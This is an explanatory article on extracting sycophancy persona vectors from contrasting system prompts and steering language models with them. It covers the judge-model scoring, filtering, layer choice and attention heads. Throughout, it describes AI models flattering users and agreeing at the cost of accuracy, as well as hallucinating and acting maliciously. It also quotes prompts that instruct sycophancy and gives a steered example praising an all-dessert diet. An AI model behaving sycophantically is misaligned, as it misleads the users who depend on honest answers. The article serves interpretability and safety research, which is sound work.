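# Persona vectors for sycophancy extracted from contrasting system prompts

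## What is a persona vector?

A persona vector is a direction in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter. Chen, Arditi, Sleight, Evans and Lindsey introduced persona vectors in 2025, along with an automated method for computing them. The method records internal activity when the model shows a trait and when it does not, then subtracts the second recording from the first. Researchers use the vectors to strengthen or weaken a trait, to monitor it during a conversation, and to identify training data likely to cause it.

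Sycophancy, one of the three traits at the centre of that work, is the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. A user suggests eating only dessert at every meal and asks for an opinion. With a sycophancy vector added to its activity, the model calls this a great idea and says it saves cooking and cleaning up. With the same vector subtracted, the model declines to recommend the diet because desserts tend to be high in sugar, calories and fat.

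Anthropic's 2025 announcement of the research, *Persona vectors*, describes sycophancy as insincere flattery. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues reran the method with a definition that also covers agreeing with users even when this makes the answer less accurate. The other two traits are hallucination, in which a model makes up facts to sound knowledgeable, and malice, in which it tries to harm or manipulate people. *Persona vectors* labels the malice vector "evil".

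Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) observe in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* that the field has no precise definition of "persona" and uses the word interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character". They use it to mean a behavioural disposition, which they specify with a written description and a scoring guide. The method does not require a model to have a personality in the human sense.

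### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates its answer one token at a time. For each token, it keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers. In GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, the vector has 1,600 entries. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its values at a particular layer and token are called an activation.

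A layer does its work in two steps. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. Leaving out a rescaling operation, Izawa and colleagues write the update from layer $\ell$ to the next as

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \mathrm{Attention}(h_\ell), \qquad h_{\ell+1} = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}(h'_\ell).$$

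Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, so a researcher can add their own vector at a middle layer, and the later layers will process it along with the rest. After the last layer, the model converts the stream's final vector into probabilities for the next token.

### Traits as directions

Persona vectors rest on the idea that some recognisable properties of text or behaviour correspond to directions in activation space, meaning particular weighted combinations of the thousands of numbers in an activation. This is the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces its current popularity to a 2022 formulation by Elhage and colleagues, in which neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The survey also warns that "feature" is hard to define. According to *Beyond Fixed Directions*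 (2026), the hypothesis predicts that the further an activation extends along the right direction, the more of the property should be present.

That prediction fails for some concepts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the evidence largely supports the hypothesis in many contexts, but cites work that found circular features for the days of the week and the months of the year. Days of the week repeat in a cycle, so they can't be ordered from less to more along a single direction. Sycophancy seems to be something a response can have more or less of, but whether one direction is enough to represent it has to be tested.

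To find a candidate direction, researchers collect responses that show the trait and responses that do not, and average the activations over the tokens of each response. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, write the persona vector at layer $\ell$ as the difference between the averages of the two sets:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h_\ell(x)$$

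Here $D^+$ is the set of responses with the trait, $D^-$ is the set without it, and $h_\ell(x)$ is the average activation over response $x$. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common, such as the subjects of the questions. It keeps everything that differs between them, which includes the trait but also any unrelated differences. If the sycophantic answers are also warmer or longer than the others, the sycophancy vector will partly represent warmth or length.

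With a vector in hand, there are two obvious things to do with it. One is to take a reading. The projection of an activation $h$ onto $v$ is how far $h$ extends in the direction of $v$:

$$\mathrm{proj}_v(h) = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The dot product $h \cdot v$ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and $\lVert v \rVert$ is the length of $v$. Panickssery and colleagues measured each token in a similar way with a vector for refusal. In a reply to a user who wanted to break into a friend's Instagram account, the words "I cannot help" scored positive and the words describing the break-in scored negative.

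The other is to intervene. Steering means adding a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model generates its answer:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$$

The number $\alpha$ is the steering coefficient. A positive value should strengthen the trait and a negative one should weaken it. Coefficients from different papers are not comparable, because researchers scale their vectors differently. Zeng and colleagues add the raw difference of averages and use coefficients of at most 2.5. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) scales every vector to length one, and then needs coefficients of around 200 on one model and 2,000 on another. Moskvoretskii and colleagues express theirs as a fraction of the typical length of an activation in the model they steer, which is probably the easiest convention to interpret.

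Comparing two persona vectors takes one more quantity. Their cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths. With thousands of dimensions, two directions picked at random are almost always close to right angles, so even a modest cosine suggests that they are related.

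Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors at successive points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released its intermediate versions. Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict text, before anyone trains it to behave as an assistant. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final counterparts, an angle of more than 70 degrees, but early vectors could still steer the finished assistant towards the trait.

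### Who decides how sycophantic an answer is?

Researchers in this area use a second language model, called the judge, to measure changes in sycophancy, because no instrument measures it directly from text. Izawa and colleagues use GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, as in the 2025 paper. The judge receives a description of the trait, the question and the response, and returns either a trait score from 0 (trait absent) to 100 (trait strongly present) or a note that the model refused to answer.

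The judge also scores the response's coherence from 0 to 100, based on whether it is clear and makes sense. Strong steering can make a model's output incoherent, and a trait score for an incoherent response means very little. When Kelkar and colleagues steered a model with one vector, it answered a factual claim about water by repeating "the truth that is the truth".

A trait score is one model's rating, based on one written definition. Panickssery and colleagues, who used GPT-4 as their judge, caution that its scores can shift with the wording of the scoring prompt and that its biases may differ from those of human raters, although its scores agreed well with their own on a sample they checked by hand. Changing the judge seems to have a limited effect. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini and gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, score the same steered answers for malice, hallucination and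 sycophancy, and the two models' scores followed similar curves as the steering grew stronger. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a comparable check on personality traits such as extraversion, in which judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all gave higher trait scores as the steering coefficient increased.

These checks support the trends more than the exact numbers. They also don't test the definition of sycophancy. If that definition combines praise with agreement, judges can all rate a response the same way without indicating which of the two it contains.

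### From "Love" minus "Hate" to an automated pipeline

Researchers were doing arithmetic on the internal vectors of neural networks before there were chatbots. In image generators, they found directions that made a generated face smile when added to its vector. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues showed that vectors could also steer the output of a frozen language model, but they had to search for each vector by numerical optimisation.

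In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed a vector without searching for one. Their method, activation addition, runs the model on two short prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts the second prompt's activations from the first's, and adds a multiple of the difference while the model processes a new prompt. The unsteered model continued the opening "I hate you because" with an insult, but continued it with a declaration of love when the "Love" minus "Hate" vector was added.

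A vector computed from a single pair of prompts is noisy. Panickssery and colleagues said that activation addition did not work consistently across behaviours and was not robust to different prompts, and they replaced the one pair with hundreds. In their method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), the two prompts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question but end with different answer letters, A or B. One letter stands for the behaviour and the other for its opposite. They record the activation at the answer letter in each prompt and average the differences over all pairs. For sycophancy, they used labelled questions about political views and language-processing research from existing Anthropic datasets.

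CAA worked on most of the seven behaviours tested, but sycophancy was one of the harder ones to steer. On multiple-choice questions, adding the hallucination vector to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 raised the average probability of the hallucinating answer from 0.54 to 0.78. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.56. Free-form answers from the smaller 7-billion-parameter model moved only a little in the intended direction, with GPT-4's average sycophancy rating going from 0.58 to 1.26 out of 10.

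CAA also needs someone to supply labelled answers for each behaviour, a requirement that the 2025 work removed. According to Anthropic, the pipeline takes a trait's name and a plain-language description, and automatically generates prompts that elicit opposing behaviours. These include contrasting system prompts (a system prompt is the instruction placed before a conversation that tells the model how to behave). The vector then comes from whole responses that the model wrote, whereas CAA uses a single letter that the researchers appended.

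Anthropic says the pipeline can in principle produce a vector for any trait, but in practice the model has to display the trait when prompted. When Zeng and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b for malicious responses, it refused, so they had no malicious responses to average over.

Participants in the Anthropic Fellows programme led the 2025 research. *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, lists the authors' affiliations as Anthropic, UT Austin, UC Berkeley and AI safety organisations including Constellation. The researchers used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which have roughly 7 and 8 billion parameters. They needed open models because reading or altering a model's activations requires access to its weights. Besides sycophancy, malice and hallucination, they experimented with politeness, apathy, humour and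 optimism.

Anthropic takes the steering results as evidence of cause and effect, because injecting the sycophancy vector makes the model start to suck up to the user. But a difference of averages captures anything that differs on average between the two sets of responses, so the vector may control something that usually accompanies sycophancy, such as warmth. The earlier CAA vector's weak effect on sycophancy is another reason for doubt. The same method yields vectors for malice and hallucination in the same space. The angles between these vectors are easy to compute, but it is much less clear what can be inferred from them about the traits themselves.

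## How is the sycophancy direction extracted from contrasting system prompts?

The extraction pipeline turns a written description of sycophancy into one vector for each layer of a model. It has seven steps:

1. A researcher writes a description of the trait.
2. A language model uses the description to write opposed system prompts, questions and a scoring guide.
3. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt.
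4. A judge model scores the answers, and the researchers drop the ones that don't fit.
5. The researchers average the activations over the tokens of each remaining answer.
6. They subtract the average for the non-sycophantic answers from the average for the sycophantic ones.
7. They choose the layer to use.

### The prompts and questions

Izawa and colleagues describe sycophancy as including praise, agreement and adapting one's views to the user's apparent stance. This description shapes both the prompts and the guide that the judge uses to score the answers.

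In *PERSONA*, which applies the same pipeline to personality traits, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet turns each trait description into five pairs of system prompts, 40 questions and a scoring guide. *PERSONA* uses half of the questions to extract the vector and the other half to test it. The questions have to give the trait a chance to appear. For sycophancy, a request to assess a user's business plan works better than a question about the boiling point of water, which gives the model little opportunity to flatter anyone.

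Each pair contains a positive prompt, which asks for the trait, and a negative prompt, which asks for its opposite. Izawa and colleagues took their sycophancy prompts from the code repository of the 2025 work. One positive prompt begins "Always adapt your opinions to match what you perceive the user's stance to be." Its negative partner begins "Maintain a consistent stance based on facts and balanced reasoning." In outline, the five pairs are:

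| Pair | The positive prompt tells the model to | The negative prompt tells the model to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | please the user and agree, even at the cost of accuracy | put accuracy and honesty first, even if this means disagreeing |
| 2 | emphasise praise and agreement so that the user feels validated | give balanced answers, with respectful disagreement where appropriate |
| 3 | match its opinions to the user's apparent stance | keep a consistent stance based on facts |
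| 4 | say what the user would find most pleasing | say what is most accurate and helpful, even if it is unwelcome |
| 5 | build rapport with flattery and excessive agreement | build rapport through respect, and mention limitations as well as strengths |

Each positive prompt opens with "You are a Sycophancy assistant." and each negative one with "You are a helpful assistant.", followed by one of these instructions. The positive prompts therefore contain the trait's name as well as a description of it.

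Using several pairs reduces the influence of any one wording. A vector from the fifth pair alone would probably lean towards compliments, and one from the third pair alone towards changing one's opinions. Averaging over all five keeps what the pairs have in common at full strength and shrinks anything peculiar to one pair to about a fifth. The opening sentences are the same in every pair, so averaging doesn't reduce their effect.

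Izawa and colleagues call the negative prompts "neutral", but these prompts contain explicit instructions against sycophancy. The vector therefore represents the difference between a model told to please and a model told to be candid. The model's behaviour without either instruction is probably somewhere in between.

Which model writes the prompts seems to matter only moderately. *PERSONA* compares vectors from four prompt writers by steering Llama-3-8B with them and scoring it on PersonalityBench, a test of how well a model expresses personality traits. The average score was 9.60 with Claude's prompts, and 9.28, 9.05 and 8.93 with prompts from Qwen models of 7, 3 and 1 billion parameters. All four scores were higher than the 8.39 that Llama-3-8B got with a simple personality prompt and no steering. The comparison did not include sycophancy.

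### Generating and filtering the answers

The model under study answers each of the 20 extraction questions under all ten system prompts, which gives 100 answers from positive prompts and 100 from negative ones. For evaluation, Izawa and colleagues combine the same ten prompts with 20 different questions to get another 200 answers. If they tested the vector on the questions they had built it from, a good result might only reflect something particular to those questions.

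A model given a positive prompt may still ignore the instruction, refuse it or answer incoherently. *Persona Matters* (2026), which applies persona vectors to writing and grading short answers, follows the 2025 work in keeping an answer only if GPT-4.1-mini scores it at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also use a threshold of 50 on both scores, and they consider the filter necessary to get a meaningful direction. An answer to a negative prompt has to show the opposite of the trait, which for sycophancy presumably means a low trait score.

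A little algebra shows why failed answers are a problem. Let $\mu^+$ be the average activation of the answers that really are sycophantic, $\mu^-$ the average for the negative prompts, and $\mu^{\mathrm{fail}}$ the average of the answers in which the positive prompt failed. If failures make up a fraction $f$ of the positive set, then without a filter the difference of averages is

$$v' = (1-f)(\mu^+ - \mu^-) + f(\mu^{\mathrm{fail}} - \mu^-).$$

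If the failures are ordinary honest answers, much like those to the negative prompts, the second term is close to zero, so the vector gets shorter but keeps its direction. If the failures are refusals or gibberish, the second term adds a component for them, which turns the vector away from sycophancy. The coherence threshold removes the gibberish, and the trait threshold removes both the honest answers and the refusals.

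Izawa and colleagues compute the trait score from the judge's 20 most likely reply tokens, which makes it finer-grained than a single number from the judge. They keep the tokens that are whole numbers from 0 to 100 and average them, weighted by probability. If the judge gave "80" a probability of 0.6 and "90" a probability of 0.4, the score would be 84.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated their extraction with DeepSeek-V4-Flash instead of GPT-4.1-mini as the judge whose scores are used to filter answers. For each of their four traits, including sycophancy, the two versions of the vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93. They also compared GPT-4.1-mini with two people, who agreed with it on 27 and 28 of 30 sycophancy comparisons. But each comparison paired an answer that GPT-4.1-mini had scored below 20 with one it had scored above 70, so this check doesn't cover the difficult filtering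 decisions, which involve scores around 50.

### Averaging and subtracting

The model produces an activation for every token of every answer, and the next step reduces each answer to a single vector. If answer $y$ has $T$ tokens and $h_{\ell,t}(y)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, its average is

$$\bar h_\ell(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_{\ell,t}(y).$$

*SYNC* (2026), which describes a system for choosing steering layers automatically, justifies the averaging by arguing that a persona belongs to the whole response, not to any one token. This seems right for sycophancy. In the answer "What a wonderful plan, you should quit your job today", no single word is sycophantic, and several would be just as likely in an honest answer. Averaging also reduces the influence of details specific to individual tokens, such as whether a token is a comma. Because each answer gets its own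 average first, a 300-token answer counts no more than a 50-token one.

*Persona Matters* computes three versions of each vector, using the average activation over the prompt's tokens, the average over the response's tokens, and the activation at the last prompt token. Its experiments use the response version. Activations on the prompt's tokens would largely reflect the prompt's wording, which differs by design between the two contrasting system prompts. Response tokens are further removed from that wording but not independent of it, because the system prompt stays in the model's context while it answers, and attention can carry information from the prompt into every response token.

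The persona vector is the average $\bar h_\ell^+$ over the sycophantic answers minus the average $\bar h_\ell^-$ over the non-sycophantic ones, $v_\ell = \bar h_\ell^+ - \bar h_\ell^-$. Before filtering, each average covers 100 answers to the same 20 questions, so the subjects of the questions cancel out. Filtering can upset this balance. If the model flatters users about their poems but not about their tax returns, the remaining sycophantic answers will be about poetry more often than the non-sycophantic ones, and the vector will slightly represent poetry as well as sycophancy. Researchers can prevent this by dropping both answers of a pair whenever either one fails the filter.

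Extracting the direction requires no training, only averages and one subtraction. *SYNC* also describes a supervised alternative, which adjusts the vector until it makes the desired responses more likely. This alternative requires a separate training run for each persona.

### An example in three dimensions

Real activations have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same with three. Suppose the sycophantic answers have an average activation of $(4, 1, 2)$ and the non-sycophantic answers an average of $(1, 1, 0)$. The persona vector is

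$$v = (4, 1, 2) - (1, 1, 0) = (3, 0, 2).$$

The second entry is zero because both sets have the same average there. It might represent the language of the conversation, which is English in both cases. The length of the vector is

$$\lVert v \rVert = \sqrt{3^2 + 0^2 + 2^2} = \sqrt{13} \approx 3.61.$$

Now take a new answer with activation $h = (3, 2, 1)$. Its projection onto the sycophancy direction is

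$$\frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert} = \frac{3 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot 2}{3.61} = \frac{11}{3.61} \approx 3.05.$$

The scale has no natural zero, so 3.05 has to be compared with the averages of the two sets. The sycophantic average projects to about 4.44 and the non-sycophantic average to about 0.83, which puts the new answer roughly 60% of the way from the non-sycophantic average to the sycophantic one. The new answer's second entry is higher than in either average, but it doesn't affect the result.

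In this example, adding $v$ once to the non-sycophantic average gives $(1, 1, 0) + (3, 0, 2) = (4, 1, 2)$, the sycophantic average. With the unscaled vector, a steering coefficient of 1 therefore corresponds to the typical difference between the two sets of answers.

### Choosing a layer

The subtraction gives a different vector at every layer, and researchers usually pick one. According to Izawa and colleagues, the 2025 work tested every fourth layer to find where intervening was most effective. For sycophancy, this was layer 20 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and layer 16 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The other traits used the same layers, except hallucination, which used layer 16 on Qwen. *Persona Matters* does no search and uses a layer about halfway through each model, because earlier studies found middle layers the most effective for steering.

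The choice of layer can make a large difference. *PERSONA* compares five layers of the same Qwen model, using a coefficient of 1 and ten personality traits. The average trait score was 50.5 at layer 5, 53.0 at layer 10, 56.9 at layer 15, 71.4 at layer 20 and 56.7 at layer 25. Much of the gain at layer 20 came from a few traits. The carelessness score was 15.6 at layer 15, 84.4 at layer 20 and 17.5 at layer 25, so a researcher who tried only layers 15 and 25 might conclude that the carelessness vector barely worked.

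Izawa and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They measured the cosine similarity between persona vectors at different layers and found that the direction changes gradually at first, turns sharply at one attention step, and then stays nearly constant. The turn comes at layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama for all six traits they studied, so the layer from the original search is at or just after the turn in both models. This doesn't explain why steering works so much less well at layer 25 than at layer 20, though a late intervention may leave too few layers to act on it. The pattern may not hold for other models, since they found several sharp turns in Google's gemma-3-12b-it.

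### Models that don't follow system prompts

The pipeline assumes a model that follows instructions. A base model, which has only been pretrained, just continues text. If its prompt is "You are a helpful assistant", it may well write more sentences of the same kind.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues needed vectors from base models, so they rewrote the prompts as descriptions of a character called Alex. In the positive version for sycophancy, Alex has a compulsion to please and abandons his opinions as soon as he senses disagreement. In the negative version, he takes pride in his intellectual honesty. They also turned the questions into unfinished sentences for the model to complete. In one, Alex is asked whether a friend's business idea is as brilliant as the friend believes. They still used five pairs of descriptions and 20 questions.

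Filtering matters more here than with a finished assistant because many of the model's continuations early in pretraining are barely language, and an average over them would be mostly noise. But filtering also means the researchers can't extract a vector from a model that can't yet write a coherent sycophantic sentence, even if something like a sycophancy direction already exists inside it.

The researchers also tried two other formats, though only for malice. In one, the model continued a dialogue in which Alex was about to speak, and in the other it continued a short story. When the model described Alex, 72% of the pairs of continuations passed the filter, compared with 28% for stories and 14% for dialogues. The vectors from all three formats could steer the model towards malice, but the cosine similarity between any two of them was below 0.5. When the researchers kept the format and changed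 the judge, the similarity was at least 0.92.

A persona vector therefore depends much more on how researchers elicit the trait than on which model scores it, at least for malice in a base model. The same is probably true, at least in part, for sycophancy. A sycophancy direction is better understood as specific to the prompts and model used to extract it.

### What the subtraction can't remove

According to *SYNC*, two responses to the same prompt differ only in how they express the persona, so averaging the differences leaves the persona direction. The first claim is too strong, because a model told to flatter will probably also write more enthusiastically and hedge less than one told to be accurate.

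In the example above, suppose that only the first entry represents sycophancy and the third represents enthusiasm. A pure sycophancy vector would then be $(3, 0, 0)$. The extracted vector, $(3, 0, 2)$, has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with it, which is an angle of about 34 degrees. An honest but enthusiastic answer with activation $(1, 1, 2)$ projects to 1.94, well above the non-sycophantic average of 0.83, although it is no more sycophantic than that average. More data wouldn't fix this, because a larger sample reduces random differences between the two sets but only makes the estimate of a systematic difference more precise.

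There is some indirect evidence that the real vector has this problem. When people compared outputs for Izawa and colleagues, the incoherent ones often contained whole words in capital letters and few line breaks, especially for passion, humour and sycophancy, three of the six traits. The researchers guess that strong steering towards these traits also amplifies emotional intensity. If so, the sycophancy vector contains a good deal of excitement, which is not part of sycophancy.

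The system prompts also differ in their opening sentences, which always call the model a "Sycophancy assistant" for positive answers and a "helpful assistant" for negative ones. Part of the vector may therefore represent playing any unusual role instead of the default one. The prompts for the other traits follow the same template, so their vectors may share this component, which matters when comparing them.

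As a control, Moskvoretskii and colleagues randomly swapped the positive and negative labels on the answers that had passed the filter, then computed the vector again. The shuffled vectors had almost no effect on the traits, while the real ones had effects 3 to 10 times larger. This rules out the possibility that any vector made from the same answers would work equally well. It doesn't show that the vector is specific to sycophancy, because shuffling the labels also mixes up enthusiasm, so a vector that consisted mostly of enthusiasm would pass the test too.

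A better remedy would be to write negative prompts that ask for answers that are honest but just as warm and confident as the sycophantic ones. Of the five pairs, only the fifth partly does this, because both of its prompts ask the model to build rapport.

### How CAA does it

Contrastive activation addition, the earlier method of Panickssery and colleagues, uses a much narrower contrast because the two texts in a pair differ only in a labelled answer letter, A or B. The model doesn't write anything, so there are no refusals or other responses to filter out. Because the answers are already labelled, the researchers don't need a judge until they test the vector.

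CAA controls unwanted differences better because both answers are single letters, so one can't be longer or more excited than the other. The letters differ, but that difference cancels out if A is the sycophantic answer as often as B. CAA also has no system prompt that names the trait.

A single-letter answer can show agreement with an opinion the user has stated, which is what the labelled questions are about, but it can't contain a compliment. The activation at that letter may therefore represent choosing an option on a test more than writing sycophantically. Persona vectors come from the model's own sycophantic prose, so they are more likely to capture praise and tone, along with everything else that changes when a model is instructed to flatter.

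## Does adding the direction make a model sycophantic?

Adding the sycophancy direction makes a model's answers more sycophantic, at least by a judge model's scores. But strong steering also makes the answers incoherent, and an unsteered model may flatter users through mechanisms other than this direction.

### The steering test

As the model writes its answer, researchers add $\alpha v_\ell$ to the activation at every response token, where $\alpha$ is the steering coefficient. This raises the activation's projection onto the sycophancy direction by a fixed amount, whatever the activation was before:

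$$\frac{(h + \alpha v)\cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert} = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert} + \alpha \lVert v \rVert$$

This is only arithmetic at one layer. The later layers could ignore the change, so researchers have to check what the model writes.

To test whether the direction controls sycophancy, researchers have the steered model answer questions that were not used in the extraction, and a judge scores the answers. If it does, the trait score should rise with a positive coefficient and fall with a negative one. Anthropic published an example for each of its three main traits. According to The Decoder's news report on the research, *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors*, the sycophancy-steered model lavished praise on the user and the hallucination-steered model invented a recipe for Martian soup.

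Anthropic's causal inference from these results is sound, though limited. The steered and unsteered runs differ only in the added vector, so a consistent difference between their answers must come from it. A correlation between projection and sycophancy would be weaker evidence, because something else, such as an enthusiastic user, might raise both.

Researchers have to add the vector to a model to find out whether it changes behaviour, because the vector's length is not a reliable guide. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compares 50 behaviours and finds no meaningful relationship between the size of the activation difference and how well steering works.

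Anthropic also fine-tuned models (trained them further) on data that induced malice, sycophancy or hallucination, then subtracted the corresponding vector while the models wrote their answers. This reversed the unwanted change but also made the models less capable, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Adding the vector during fine-tuning instead, which Anthropic calls preventative steering, caused little or no loss of capability.

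### Amplifying and suppressing a trait

Izawa and colleagues say the 2025 work concentrated on suppressing traits. They steered the same two models in both directions, using vectors for six traits: sycophancy, malice, hallucination, humour, passion and a defeatist persona they call "loser". They added the vectors to the residual stream after the MLP step, at the layers recommended based on the 2025 search. For each trait, they generated 200 evaluation answers and averaged the scores over five runs.

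Amplifying or suppressing a trait eventually reduced coherence, but amplifying did so at smaller coefficients and more steeply. This was true of all six traits on both models. A system prompt told Qwen to be funny, and the question was how to recycle household items. The scores of four of its humour answers show how fast coherence can collapse.

| Steering coefficient | Trait score (humour) | Coherence score |
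|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 |
| 1 | 91.2 | 45.6 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 |
| 2 | 68.8 | 2.2 |

The system prompt had already made the answer funny, so steering could add little. A coefficient of 1 adds the full difference between typical answers with and without the trait. If the answer already has the trait, this pushes the activations well past the model's normal range. Izawa and colleagues explain the asymmetry in a similar way, saying that extreme personas are far from the model's usual output, whereas suppressing a trait moves the model back towards it.

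Standard tests mostly failed to detect the collapse in coherence. MMLU scores fell by at most 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at steering strengths that made the model's text incoherent. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is under the unsteered model, didn't track coherence on Qwen and tracked it only roughly on Llama. Scores on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, declined modestly, but coherence collapsed at smaller coefficients.

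These stable MMLU scores seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that subtracting the direction made models less capable. One possible reason is that Anthropic steered models after fine-tuning them on harmful data, while Izawa and colleagues steered the original models. MMLU is also a poor test of whether steering damages writing, because a model may choose the right multiple-choice answer even if it can't write a coherent paragraph.

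The judge's instructions allow a coherence score of 100 only for answers that contain no hallucinations, so amplifying hallucination lowers coherence partly by definition. The problem is smaller for sycophancy, since a flattering answer can still be clear.

### Three attention heads

Izawa and colleagues suspected that coherence suffers because the residual stream combines the outputs of all earlier layers, so a vector taken from it contains a lot besides the trait. They looked for the components that produce the trait.

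An initial experiment used a separate persona vector for the output of each attention step and each MLP step. When these vectors were added one at a time, with a coefficient of 2.5 and negative system prompts, the trait score rose substantially only at the attention step in layer 14 on Llama and layer 20 on Qwen, or layer 19 on Qwen for hallucination. Steering the output of MLP steps had very little effect.

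An attention step consists of several heads, which work in parallel and each add their own vector to the result. If $a$ is the persona vector for the whole attention step and $c_i$ is the part that comes from head $i$, then $a = \sum_i c_i$. The researchers score each head by the dot product

$$s_i = c_i \cdot a.$$

All the heads' scores add up to $\lVert a \rVert^2$, so we can read each score as a share of the total. A head that pushes against the trait gets a negative score.

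A few heads had much higher scores than the rest. On Llama, heads 24, 30 and 32 of layer 14 scored highest for all six traits. On Qwen, heads 3, 5 and 28 of layer 20 scored highest for sycophancy and four other traits. The paper presents these Qwen heads as common to all six traits, but its list of settings shows that hallucination used three other heads, in layer 19.

Steering any one of these heads with a coefficient of 7.5 raised the trait scores, but the most effective head varied by trait. Izawa and colleagues call them Style Modulation Heads because they seem to affect an answer's style more than its factual content.

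Sycophancy and malice share these heads, but not necessarily a direction. Each head outputs a vector with many entries, so the same head can help set different manners, writing one pattern for flattery and another for cruelty.

In two larger models, gemma-3-12b-it and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, heads of this kind were spread over several layers. When the researchers steered the attention output or single heads in gemma, coherence did not collapse even at the coefficient that maximised the trait score, so the collapse may depend a good deal on the model.

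### Sycophancy scores at each steering site

Izawa and colleagues compared five places to steer by how much of the trait each can produce while coherence stays at 80 or above. Without that threshold, a site could score well by producing extremely sycophantic gibberish, which isn't useful.

Let $t(c)$ be the highest trait score that any coefficient achieves with a coherence of at least $c$. The site's score is the average of $t(c)$ from 80 up to $c_{\max}$, the highest coherence level that all the sites can reach:

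$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{c_{\max} - 80}\int_{80}^{c_{\max}} t(c)\,dc$$

Suppose a site produces a trait score of 5 at coherence 96, 30 at coherence 88 and 70 at coherence 60, and that $c_{\max}$ is 96. The last result doesn't count because its coherence is below 80. The best trait score is 30 for minimum coherence requirements between 80 and 88, and 5 for those between 88 and 96, which gives an average of 17.5. This average is lower than 30, the highest trait score the site produces while remaining coherent.

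For suppression, the researchers start from positive prompts and subtract the vector, and the scale appears to be reversed so that higher numbers mean less of the trait. For amplification, they start from negative prompts and add it. These are the sycophancy results on a more conservative version of the score:

| Where the vector is added | Qwen, amplifying | Qwen, suppressing | Llama, amplifying | Llama, suppressing |
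|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the MLP step | 9.6 | 73.2 | 19.1 | 42.2 |
| Residual stream after the attention step | 19.9 | 83.8 | 17.9 | 52.6 |
| Output of the attention step | 24.5 | 80.6 | 13.0 | 58.2 |
| The three heads | 31.5 | 90.1 | 23.0 | 90.6 |
| The three heads and those opposing them | 30.2 | 89.9 | 8.5 | 68.9 |

The three heads score best in all four columns, and the usual site, the residual stream after the MLP step, scores worst in three. For amplification on Llama, though, the residual stream after the attention step ranks first and the heads second under the more generous version of the score. That version also gives much higher numbers, raising the two residual-stream results for amplification on Qwen from 9.6 and 19.9 to 22.7 and 40.1.

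Suppression works far better than amplification everywhere. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), which proposes a different steering method, similarly reports that suppressing undesirable behaviour is often straightforward, but amplifying it is harder in models trained to follow instructions. The negative prompts make amplification harder still because they tell the model to put accuracy ahead of pleasing the user, and the vector has to overcome that instruction.

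Adding $\alpha$ times each head's own persona vector to its output has the same effect as adding $\alpha(c_i + c_j + c_k)$ to the residual stream just after the attention step. The interventions in the three middle rows of the table therefore act at the same point in the model and differ only in the vector added. The vector built from three heads works better than the full residual-stream vector, which suggests that the full vector contains components that damage the text without making it more sycophantic.

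### Does the model use this direction itself?

A successful steering test shows that adding the vector at some strength is sufficient to produce answers that a judge calls sycophantic. It doesn't show that activity along this direction causes sycophancy when the model runs without steering.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found that steering vectors can change a model's answers without recreating the activation that the model normally reaches at the steering layer. They studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as translating English into Spanish, and which researchers build by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads. They compared these vectors with the natural change in activation, which is the difference between a prompt that demonstrates the task correctly and one with scrambled examples.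 The vectors that changed the models' answers were 77 times as long as the natural change on a Qwen model and 26 times as long on a Llama model. At its natural size, each vector had less than 2% of the effect of copying the correct activations into all the remaining layers. Copying in the correct activation at the steering layer alone also did almost nothing.

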